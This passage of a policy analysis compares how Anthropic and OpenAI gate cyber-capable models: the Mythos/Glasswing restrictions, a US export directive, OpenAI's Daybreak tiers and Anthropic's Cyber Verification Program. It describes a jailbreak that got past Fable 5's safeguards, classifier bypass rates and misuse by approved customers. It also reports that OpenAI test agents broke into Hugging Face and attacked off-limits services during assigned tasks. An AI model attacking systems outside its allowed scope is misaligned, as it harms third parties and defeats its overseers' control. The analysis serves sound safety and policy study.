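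The hardest case is a genuine customer who turns to misuse. The same Anthropic report describes an extortionist who claimed that two companies had paid them legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws. The person had also broken into and extorted both companies. If the claim is true, this person could have offered the payments as proof of honest security work. A stricter document check would not have helped, because the documents would have been genuine. A provider can only watch what such a customer does, which is difficult if the customer also has zero data retention.

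These weaknesses also affect combined triggers. A scheme that gives trusted hospitals more access than unknown firms depends on telling them apart, as do capability triggers that lead to an identity check. Anthropic's rule shows the problem most plainly because it depends entirely on knowing who the customer is. The comparison of designs covers in more detail how often such checks go wrong.

### Why keep a rule that people evade

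Anthropic's rule has still been useful, most clearly as a reason to close accounts. Distillation is not illegal, and Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that current export controls did not cover unauthorized distillation at scale, so providers have to rely largely on their own terms. If the terms exclude a customer, Anthropic can close the account without first proving what the customer planned to do with the answers.

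Two biology cases show the advantage of the customer trigger, which stopped work that the capability filter had allowed. One researcher used Claude to build a collection of venom toxins and software for improving them, and another used it to redesign several toxins. Anthropic's biological safety classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons and these were new compounds with possible medical uses. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts under its regional policy. But the venom project had explicit medical goals, including new painkillers and antidepressants, and the regional policy would have ended it even if it had posed no danger.

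The rule also makes access more expensive and riskier for excluded companies. An excluded lab has to keep paying intermediaries and replacing accounts, and it may lose access in the middle of a project. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Resellers often keep copies of what passes through them, so an excluded company also risks exposing its own code or plans. These expenses and risks probably deter a listed company's subsidiary, which has lawyers and trade secrets to protect, much more than they deter a state-backed spy. An ordinary business also can't easily build a product on access that might end at any time. Nobody has measured how many companies obeyed the rule, because those that did left no fraudulent accounts to count.

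Public accusations may add little to this. A Lawfare commentary doubted that the White House's plan to share information and coordinate defenses would frighten Chinese labs, and the campaigns Anthropic later uncovered support that doubt.

According to the September report, all the distillation attacks Anthropic had found since February targeted models on general sale. It had seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public could not use. A model with few approved customers gives attackers far fewer accounts to hide among, but they may also have stayed away because they could get enough from the models anyone can buy.

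## Claude Mythos: a model withheld because of what it can do

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because of the model's abilities, regardless of who the buyer was. This was a capability trigger applied to a whole model, so even an American hospital with a spotless record could not simply sign up for it. On April 7, 2026, the company announced that it would provide the model only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organizations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software.

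Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the test results behind the decision. Over a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without exposing the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

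Anthropic compared AI with people because capability has no unit, and concluded that models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not set a score above which a model becomes too dangerous to sell. Removing the hacking skill would have been difficult because, according to Anthropic, it comes from the model's general strength in coding and reasoning, which is what ordinary customers pay for. Classifiers could block the dangerous answers, but Anthropic wanted to test new ones on a weaker Opus model first. Meanwhile, people who wanted Mythos Preview for harmless work could not use it either.

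The company also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. But Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, point out that restricted access makes a developer's claims harder for outsiders to verify. The partners' results offer some support for the company's claims. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

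### Choosing the partners

Anthropic gave eleven outside launch partners access to the withheld model: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and Apple, Cisco, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Accounts that put the initial group with access at about 40 seem to leave out the launch partners, while Anthropic's later figure of roughly 50 includes them.

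Open-source maintainers could apply for Mythos Preview through a separate program, but the April announcement gave other organizations no way to apply. Members would use the model on their own systems and on open-source code, and share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits to cover much of the cost.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. That brought the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The company declined to name the new members. Some came from industries largely absent from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare, and many were vendors whose code other organizations rely on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

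Banks do customer due diligence mainly to find out how likely a customer is to do harm. Anthropic was looking for organizations where an attack would do the most harm to others. A company can easily meet that criterion and still be careless about which of its employees use a powerful model. The criterion also favors suppliers over their customers. A hospital with vulnerable patient records would have had little chance of an invitation, but the firm that makes its records software might have had a good chance.

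Each of the new organizations had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but the announcement does not list the requirements. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a partner had to do more than, say, restrict the model to a few named employees.

In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without permission. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. If the report is right, the group got in through a contractor's access, which better vetting of the partners would not have prevented.

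CISA, the American cyberdefense agency, was among the obvious candidates for access, but according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026), it got full access only around June 10. A week later, the White House had still not set clear parameters for how the agency should use the model.

### A public version, withdrawn after three days

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing on June 2, it wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the safeguards as robust enough for general use. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic settled for strong but imprecise safeguards, accepting that they would block a good deal of harmless work.

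Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. They block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin, so someone who finds a small gap in the filter will often reach only harmless material. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

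Three days after the launch, Anthropic received a US government export-control directive requiring it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

Whether the order applied depended on both the model and the user, so it was a combined trigger. Under its wording, an American could have kept using Fable 5 and a French citizen Opus 4.8. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* also notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown.

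Although the order was supposed to treat customers differently, Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Its regional rules had given it reasons to learn where customers were and who owned them, but it couldn't determine a user's citizenship from either fact. Even a thoroughly vetted American hospital would have had to check its staff's citizenship, because it employs foreign nurses and engineers. With some notice, Anthropic might have collected the missing information, though asking that many people for passports would also have been a burden.

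The order also left a gap in its coverage of capable models. It named only the two newest models, and Anthropic said that access to all its others would continue. Those would have included Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as comparable to it, or somewhat stronger, in most cases.

### What the government was worried about

The letter gave no details of the national security concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

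Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the vulnerabilities. Every model tested could write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. The company had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted its product back on sale, but it was right to compare models, since a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new is a poor reason to withdraw a model.

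A government that wants to act on a capability trigger needs to decide how much extra capability is enough. Anthropic and its partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have started to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. It would cover how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could obtain it. If Anthropic's tests are correct, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. No such scale existed in June, so the company and the government had no shared way to judge whether the finding was serious.

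On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that there were around 100 of them. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, thus returned while the heavily filtered Fable 5 was still unavailable to everyone. This order makes little sense under a pure capability trigger, but it is reasonable if the authorities also considered who would use the model. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

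Anthropic made concessions along the way. It trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Ordinary programmers are therefore inconvenienced by the fix for a gap that, by Anthropic's account, was barely dangerous. The company also promised designated government partners expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and safeguards before a broad release. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a fragile truce.

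### A license in all but name

While Anthropic's models were still offline, the government intervened in a release by OpenAI. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on June 26, OpenAI confirmed that, at first, only a small group of organizations that the federal government had vetted would get its GPT-5.6 models. The company added that it did not think such an arrangement "should become the long-term default". The government's vetting was a change from April, when Anthropic itself had picked the recipients of its restricted model.

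The directive to Anthropic relied on export controls rather than a licensing law. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI received a request. On June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models. Just Security, a legal publication, notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance, and argues that the administration could not lawfully have created either without authority from Congress.

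Critics on both the right and the left say the practice amounts to licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the order set up a preapproval system that companies can't really refuse, and cites Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only" and adds that the administration reportedly finalized it in early August but declined to publish it. A Lawfare analysis in October also called the result a licensing system in practice.

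They have a good case, because OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after the government had shown that it could force a competitor's best models off the market, and so was not very free to refuse. In one respect, though, the arrangement is worse than a license, because an AI developer cannot look up which capability will prompt the government to intervene. License applicants can usually read the conditions and appeal a refusal. Banks can also read FATF's recommendations, even though these leave them plenty of judgment.

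Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that is transparent and based on technical facts. It said the June order did not meet that standard.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

Most people could not use Mythos Preview in any form. That changed with the June 9 launch, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In the system card for their September successors, Anthropic (2026) calls Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 "two configurations" of one model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, describes the same arrangement. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organizations with beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer.

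Anthropic therefore now restricts the grant, in this case reduced filtering, rather than the model. If the hospital asks Fable 5.2 to redesign its appointment system, it gets the same model as a Mythos customer. The difference appears when its security team wants to confirm that the flaw in the records software is exploitable. This difference can be small. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and the gap comes from tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

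The same page shows why restricting a model by name would not have worked for long. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, while Opus 5.5, a cheaper model on general sale, scored 67.6% with its safeguards switched off. Opus 5.5 also beat Mythos 5.1 on a second such test. If Anthropic had guarded only the models called Mythos, within weeks it would have been selling a stronger model to everyone without safeguards. Instead, it puts cybersecurity safeguards on Opus 5.5 as well, and security teams must apply to get them reduced.

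The trigger is now narrower and affects far fewer people. In April, it stopped anyone who wanted to use Mythos Preview, whatever the purpose. It now stops people only when they ask for work that the classifiers block. The safety margin is wide, so this includes some programmers fixing ordinary bugs.

The drawback is that the public now has access to a model that still has dangerous abilities behind a filter. An attacker first had to get access to Mythos Preview, while one with a Fable account needs only a good enough jailbreak. In Anthropic's testing before the June launch, outside researchers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would let a user work as if the safeguards were absent, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks someone will probably find one eventually, and relies on monitoring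 to catch its use before the jailbreak spreads. Withholding the model protected better against jailbreaks but denied its benefits to nearly everyone.

### The defenders who were left out

Defenders of ordinary organizations had the most to lose from a small cohort. Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a quarantine, which buys time but cures nobody. They do not oppose it, and in 2025 they had proposed small coalitions between AI developers and companies such as Apple and CrowdStrike. They object that the first Glasswing cohort leaned heavily toward large American firms, while many hospitals, utilities and port authorities have old systems, too little money for security and trouble hiring experts.

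Such a quarantine also works only for a short time. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that models with downloadable weights trail the leading ones by about eight months. When those models gain similar abilities, attackers will be able to use them without anyone's permission, and a hospital that never had access will have had no chance to prepare.

Starting small has a reasonable defense. If Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw in its own code, everyone who installs the update benefits, including organizations outside Glasswing. Anthropic also says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. Giving thousands more organizations a tool for finding them could make the backlog worse.

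But this works only for flaws that a supplier can fix for everyone. The hospital already has a fix. It needs to know whether the flaw can be exploited on its own version, and its supplier may not be able to answer that quickly.

Anthropic largely accepts that the cohort was too small. When it announced the expansion in June, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. The roughly 200 members at the time were at most about one in a thousand of them. Anthropic said it would keep adding partners while it worked to release these abilities safely to everyone. It also pointed to Claude Security, a product that uses its public models to scan code and suggest fixes. The expansion came six days before Ee and Kraprayoon's article and brought in some of the sectors they name, so their point about who was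 in the first cohort was already somewhat weaker when the article appeared.

Ee and Kraprayoon also point out that a hospital needs staff who can supervise the model, judge its findings and install fixes without interrupting care, which is a harder problem for an AI company to address. They want governments to help pay for this, and cite an American program that is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospital systems. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into its Cyber Verification Program, which now has three tiers. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the program takes applications from security teams, so a hospital that has one no longer needs to wait for an invitation.

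## OpenAI's cybersecurity access, from identity checks to Daybreak Red

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026, two months before Project Glasswing. From the start, individual researchers could join by passing an automated identity check. In an April action plan, OpenAI rejected both unrestricted release and limiting the strongest cyber abilities to "a small number of selected organizations", a phrase that fairly described Glasswing at the time. By November, OpenAI was offering a new security model to only a few selected customers.

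The ratings in the table below use OpenAI's scale, on which Critical is the highest level and High is the second highest.

| 2026 | What OpenAI granted | Who could get it | What it checked or required | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex with fewer interruptions to security work | Individuals who verified their identity; some teams, by invitation, for more permissive models | Proof of identity | High |
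| April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers | Proof of being a genuine cybersecurity defender | High |
| May | Preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders of critical infrastructure | Stronger verification and a login that resists phishing | High |
| August | Daybreak Blue: GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards | Approved individuals and organizations doing defensive work | Identity, account security, approved uses and legal attestations | High |
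| August | Daybreak Red: GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved applicants whose work includes advanced vulnerability research or simulated attacks | The same, with a separate request for Red | High |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers | Further approval; by default, direct requests only from approved networks | Critical |

### From a photo ID to proof of the job

For OpenAI's first check, users sent a photo of a government ID, which a company called Persona processed, according to the blogger Willison (2026). In return, OpenAI relaxed safeguards that had often hindered security work, but still prohibited stealing data, creating or spreading malware, and testing systems without authorization. This was a capability trigger, because people had to show ID only if they wanted help that the safeguards might otherwise block.

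An ID doesn't show whether someone defends computers for a living. In April, OpenAI added tiers for users willing to also prove that they were defenders, and reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest tiers. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) reported that individuals could still start online, while enterprise teams applied through an OpenAI account representative. A representative can ask questions that aren't on an online form, but a small hospital may not have a representative.

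The organizations that had signed up by then were much like Glasswing's. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 of them, mostly large banks and security firms, and five were also among Glasswing's eleven outside launch partners. OpenAI also tried to reach smaller teams, committing $10 million in usage credits to groups with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

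In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) included an example much like the hospital's problem. A user asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, to check that a fix had worked. The standard GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer substitutes, such as a program that looks up which version is installed. With Trusted Access, the same model wrote and tested the exploit. When the user asked for the exploit to be run against a live server, GPT-5.5 refused even with Trusted Access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber ran it.

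Trusted Access might therefore be enough if the hospital can set up a test copy of its records system, but it would need GPT-5.5-Cyber to test the live system.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were still running into high refusal rates across the leading models. That month, OpenAI introduced two tiers, Blue and Red, in its Daybreak program. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders. It lists checking that a patch works as one of Blue's uses but puts exploit validation under Red. The hospital's request falls between the two, because its team wants to confirm an exploit to decide whether to install a patch.

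OpenAI also made accounts harder to steal. From September 1, individual Daybreak members had to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026) reports that requests to GPT-6 Cyber sent directly from a customer's software must come from approved networks by default. Such controls would have made it much harder for the criminal who used a stolen access key to reach Claude.

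In November, approval for Red still did not guarantee access to everything in the tier. OpenAI was only then opening GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers, and GPT-6 Cyber required separate approval. OpenAI planned to open GPT-6 Cyber to all Red customers over the following weeks.

### How a test result becomes a restriction

High and Critical are levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy first published in December 2023 for identifying dangerous abilities and planning the company's response. The framework also covers biology, where OpenAI has separate access programs. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, one way a model can reach High in cybersecurity is by developing working remote exploits for zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker.

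OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways a model could reach Critical. It could find zero-days of every severity and develop working exploits for them in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Or it could devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets, given only a general goal. The hospital's flaw is already public and has a fix, so a model could confirm it and still be far below Critical.

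Neither definition specifies a passing test score, so OpenAI has to combine test results with expert judgment, and it has tended to act before it is certain. In December 2025, it said it would plan as though each new model could reach High. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a hacker breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, had just risen from 27% to 76% in three months.

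OpenAI was similarly cautious in August 2026 with Astra, then an unreleased model. After a few days of testing, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical. The new restrictions first affected its own staff, as it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It added protection for the weights and began monitoring the model for risky actions even during training. Axios reported that the company also delayed the release.

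Four weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the general public. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that it was the company's first model to reach Critical. Nine months earlier, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) had described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release. OpenAI responded to the rating by strengthening its safeguards. It trained Astra to resist jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol and added monitoring of the model's behavior whenever it uses tools. OpenAI also did not give the public all of Astra's cybersecurity abilities, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

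OpenAI does not decide who can use a model by its rating alone. From September, anyone could use Astra, which was rated Critical, but people had to apply for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was rated only High. GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses far fewer requests, and OpenAI had said in April that models trained to be more permissive need more restrictive deployment.

A model's test results thus affect customers indirectly. If the model receives a high rating, OpenAI puts strong safeguards on the general version, which also block some legitimate defensive work. Defenders who need to do that work must apply for a version with fewer safeguards, and OpenAI asks for more information about them as it removes more safeguards.

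GPT-6 Cyber is OpenAI's first specialist security model with a Critical rating, and OpenAI has been more careful with it than with the earlier ones. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, says initial access was limited to a small group because of concern that the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands. Google had also given vetted defenders first access when it launched Gemini 4 Argon in September.

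Outside tests support OpenAI's view that Astra was a large step up. Irregular, a security lab that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 226 challenges based on real systems. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated network with stronger defenses than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke through in every completed run, while Sol never did.

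AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for this test, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results. But the ability is present in a model on general sale. Whether customers can use that ability depends largely on how well the safeguards hold, as with Anthropic's Fable models.

### More permission than skill

The largest measured difference between the tiers is how often the models refuse. OpenAI tested the models on a set of advanced requests it wrote, such as developing chains of exploits and getting around login checks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. An earlier Red model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed only 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

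Blue made so little difference because it affects only one of OpenAI's two layers of protection. It removes the separate systems that screen requests, but the model is still trained to refuse some requests. OpenAI had to train a different model to get past those refusals. Blue probably helps much more with everyday work such as reviewing code, which this test did not cover.

A model can complete a request but do it badly. ExploitGym measures skill more directly by testing whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*, an entry in a software directory, relays OpenAI figures of 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber and 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Both are Red models, so the scores show that the tier's best model improved between August and November, not that there is a gap between Red and the other tiers.

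The gap between the specialist and general models is smaller and less consistent. OpenAI said in May that it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test. In August, GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym but worse on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, partly because its reports were sometimes too short. Sol also did best on a harder exploit test under the standard limits.

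OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cybersecurity tasks. Irregular, however, found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber was stronger on long, multi-step tasks. Neither model could get past fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges.

Red customers therefore pass extra checks mainly to get fewer refusals, and only partly to get a model that is better at hacking. The checks are still worthwhile, because a capable model is of little use to a criminal if it refuses their requests. But an attacker who found a reliable way around Astra's safeguards would gain much of what a Red customer has without applying.

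### Who counts as trusted

OpenAI's stated position amounts to a combination of customer-based and capability-based triggers. In April the company wrote that cyber risk "isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user, the trust signals around them and their level of access. Trust signals are evidence that a user is a legitimate defender, and OpenAI wants them to count for more as the access becomes more powerful.

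Two customers who wanted the same model could face different requirements. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber first to defenders of critical infrastructure, and in November it gave them their own group within Daybreak Red. Individuals who used the most permissive models in the spring had to turn on extra account security, while an organization could instead attest that its own login system resisted phishing.

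A customer's record can also reduce their access. Astra can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users OpenAI flags as potentially high-risk, even if they have not applied for anything. OpenAI does not explain in its safety overview what leads to a flag, and a hospital team that kept asking about exploits before it joined Daybreak might look suspicious.

OpenAI wants to make such decisions by "clear, objective criteria" and to automate them over time. It argues that no company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The reason is partly fairness, since an independent researcher with good evidence should have the same chance as a bank that knows someone at OpenAI. The reason is also practical, since the program was already expanding in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, too many for people to interview.

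The facts that are easiest for a computer to check establish little. A computer can match a face to a passport in seconds, but it can't easily tell whether a client agreed to a penetration test (a simulated attack meant to expose weaknesses). OpenAI's program reflects this difference. The company automated identity checks from the beginning but still selects the first customers for its most powerful security model.

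Starting with a few customers can be consistent with OpenAI's aim if access later widens, and there are some signs that it will. Besides its plans for Red, OpenAI said in November it was extending early Astra access through Blue to more organizations and to individual security researchers.

### When OpenAI cannot see the work

OpenAI limits its permissive models most where it has the least visibility into how they are used. In May it wrote that broader access requires more confidence in who is using a model, what systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorized. An identity check can establish who the user is, but OpenAI usually has to see the prompts or the model's actions to learn about the target, and it may need to ask the customer about authorization.

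This is why zero data retention is a bigger problem for a permissive model than for an ordinary one. A provider that keeps no records can still block dangerous requests to an ordinary model as they arrive. A Red model is supposed to accept many of those requests, so OpenAI has to rely more on monitoring what customers do over time. Without records, OpenAI depends heavily on having approved the right customer.

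The hospital may be able to avoid some of this conflict by testing the flaw on a copy of its system filled with invented patient records. OpenAI could then keep the prompts without receiving real medical records. But the prompts would still reveal a weakness in the hospital's software, and the hospital might reasonably want as few copies of that information as possible.

In April, OpenAI had also warned of limits on third-party platforms, where it knows less about the user. But by August, it was offering both Daybreak tiers through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for using AI models. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) explains that customers must first enroll in Daybreak and get approval.

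Like the banking rule for payable-through accounts, this arrangement addresses who the customer is. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how much of customers' activity on Bedrock it can see, so the target and the authorization may still be hard to check.

### Misuse by approved users

It is fairly clear that an approved user could find serious software flaws with these models. In an early research campaign, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated high severity. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, each of which could help an attacker gain greater control of a machine. OpenAI reported the flaws it found so that others could fix them, but a dishonest customer could keep similar flaws secret and use or sell them.

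OpenAI's tests provide very little evidence about how often this happens. The 95.0% completion rate would be the same if criminals had sent every request. One of OpenAI's examples asks for a tool that gets past a Mac's password protection and decrypts Chrome's cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, while Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber refused. A penetration tester might need such a tool, but a thief could use the cookies to get into someone's accounts. The test shows that the model helps whoever has access, so preventing misuse depends heavily on whom OpenAI approves.

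Account security measures such as hardware keys and approved networks keep strangers out of an honest customer's account, but they don't stop a customer who passed every check and later turns to extortion. OpenAI relies on monitoring to catch such customers. Outsiders could judge that monitoring better if OpenAI let testers with approved accounts attempt realistic misuse and published how long it took to detect them. The number of accounts OpenAI closes would be less informative because it leaves out customers who were never caught.

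OpenAI has more thoroughly tested the related danger that the model itself will attack something it shouldn't. In July, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult assignment and surrounds it with poorly protected services that are off limits. GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked one of them in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. When OpenAI added its usual safety instructions, it saw no violations by GPT-6 Cyber.

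This is an improvement for honest customers, who don't want their security tool to access someone else's network. But OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model that stays within the scope "that researchers set". If a customer falsely lists a hospital's server as their own, the model can attack the hospital while staying within scope. To prevent that, someone has to check who owns the server.

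## Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program: three levels of access and three levels of proof

Before Anthropic lets customers attempt more serious attacks, it asks for more evidence that they have the right to attack the system. Its Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 6, 2026, and is probably the most complete combined trigger that any AI company has published. Customers need a tier that covers the work they want to do, but which tiers they can apply for and what they have to prove depend on what kind of customer they are.

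Before October, all members of the program got the same reduced filtering, and only on Opus and Sonnet models. Mythos went to members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic then merged the two programs. Every tier now includes the same models, among them Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but the tiers differ in how much security work the classifiers allow. Nobody has to join for everyday secure programming, because the public models will review code, patch known problems and sort security alerts.

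Anthropic has changed several details since the launch. By early December, the rules were as follows.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration tests and simulated attacks, writing exploits and offensive tools | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
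| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| Evidence | Verified identity or business details, description of the work | The same, plus proof of a genuine testing team or firm | Verified business details, authorization to test such systems, and a list of work that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Controls the applicant attests to | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, the same key replacement, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The same as Red Team, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
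| Approved users | No default limit for organizations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for review | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |
| US government role | None stated | None stated | Takes part in reviewing every application |

An access key works like a password for a customer's software. Under these rules, the criminal who used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations would have lost it within a week. From December 15, Defense Access will also require a login that a fake website can't capture, and will stop accepting long-lived keys.

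The hospital with the flaw in its records software fits the first tier, Defense Access, which covers confirming vulnerabilities. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* lists regional hospitals as eligible. The hospital's team could still have trouble because its request comes close to writing an exploit, which is Red Team work.

### How much each tier unlocks

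*Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test of the boundaries between tiers. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 ten challenges that each required planning and carrying out a multi-stage attack. The model tried each one five times under the safeguards for each level of access. With the safeguards for customers outside the program, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded.

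Under Red Team Access, the safeguards blocked none of the 50 attempts. The model completed 34 of them, which Todd notes is the same success rate it had with no safeguards.

Defense Access is not supposed to cover attacks like these, so the 46 blocks are mostly good news, although four complete attacks got through. The Red Team result is more worrying because the classifiers offer almost no protection against this kind of misuse once Anthropic has approved a customer for that tier. The company then has to rely on having chosen the right customer and on noticing if it chose wrongly. That is a good reason for the second tier to require much more evidence than the first.

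### A bounty hunter, a testing firm and a power company

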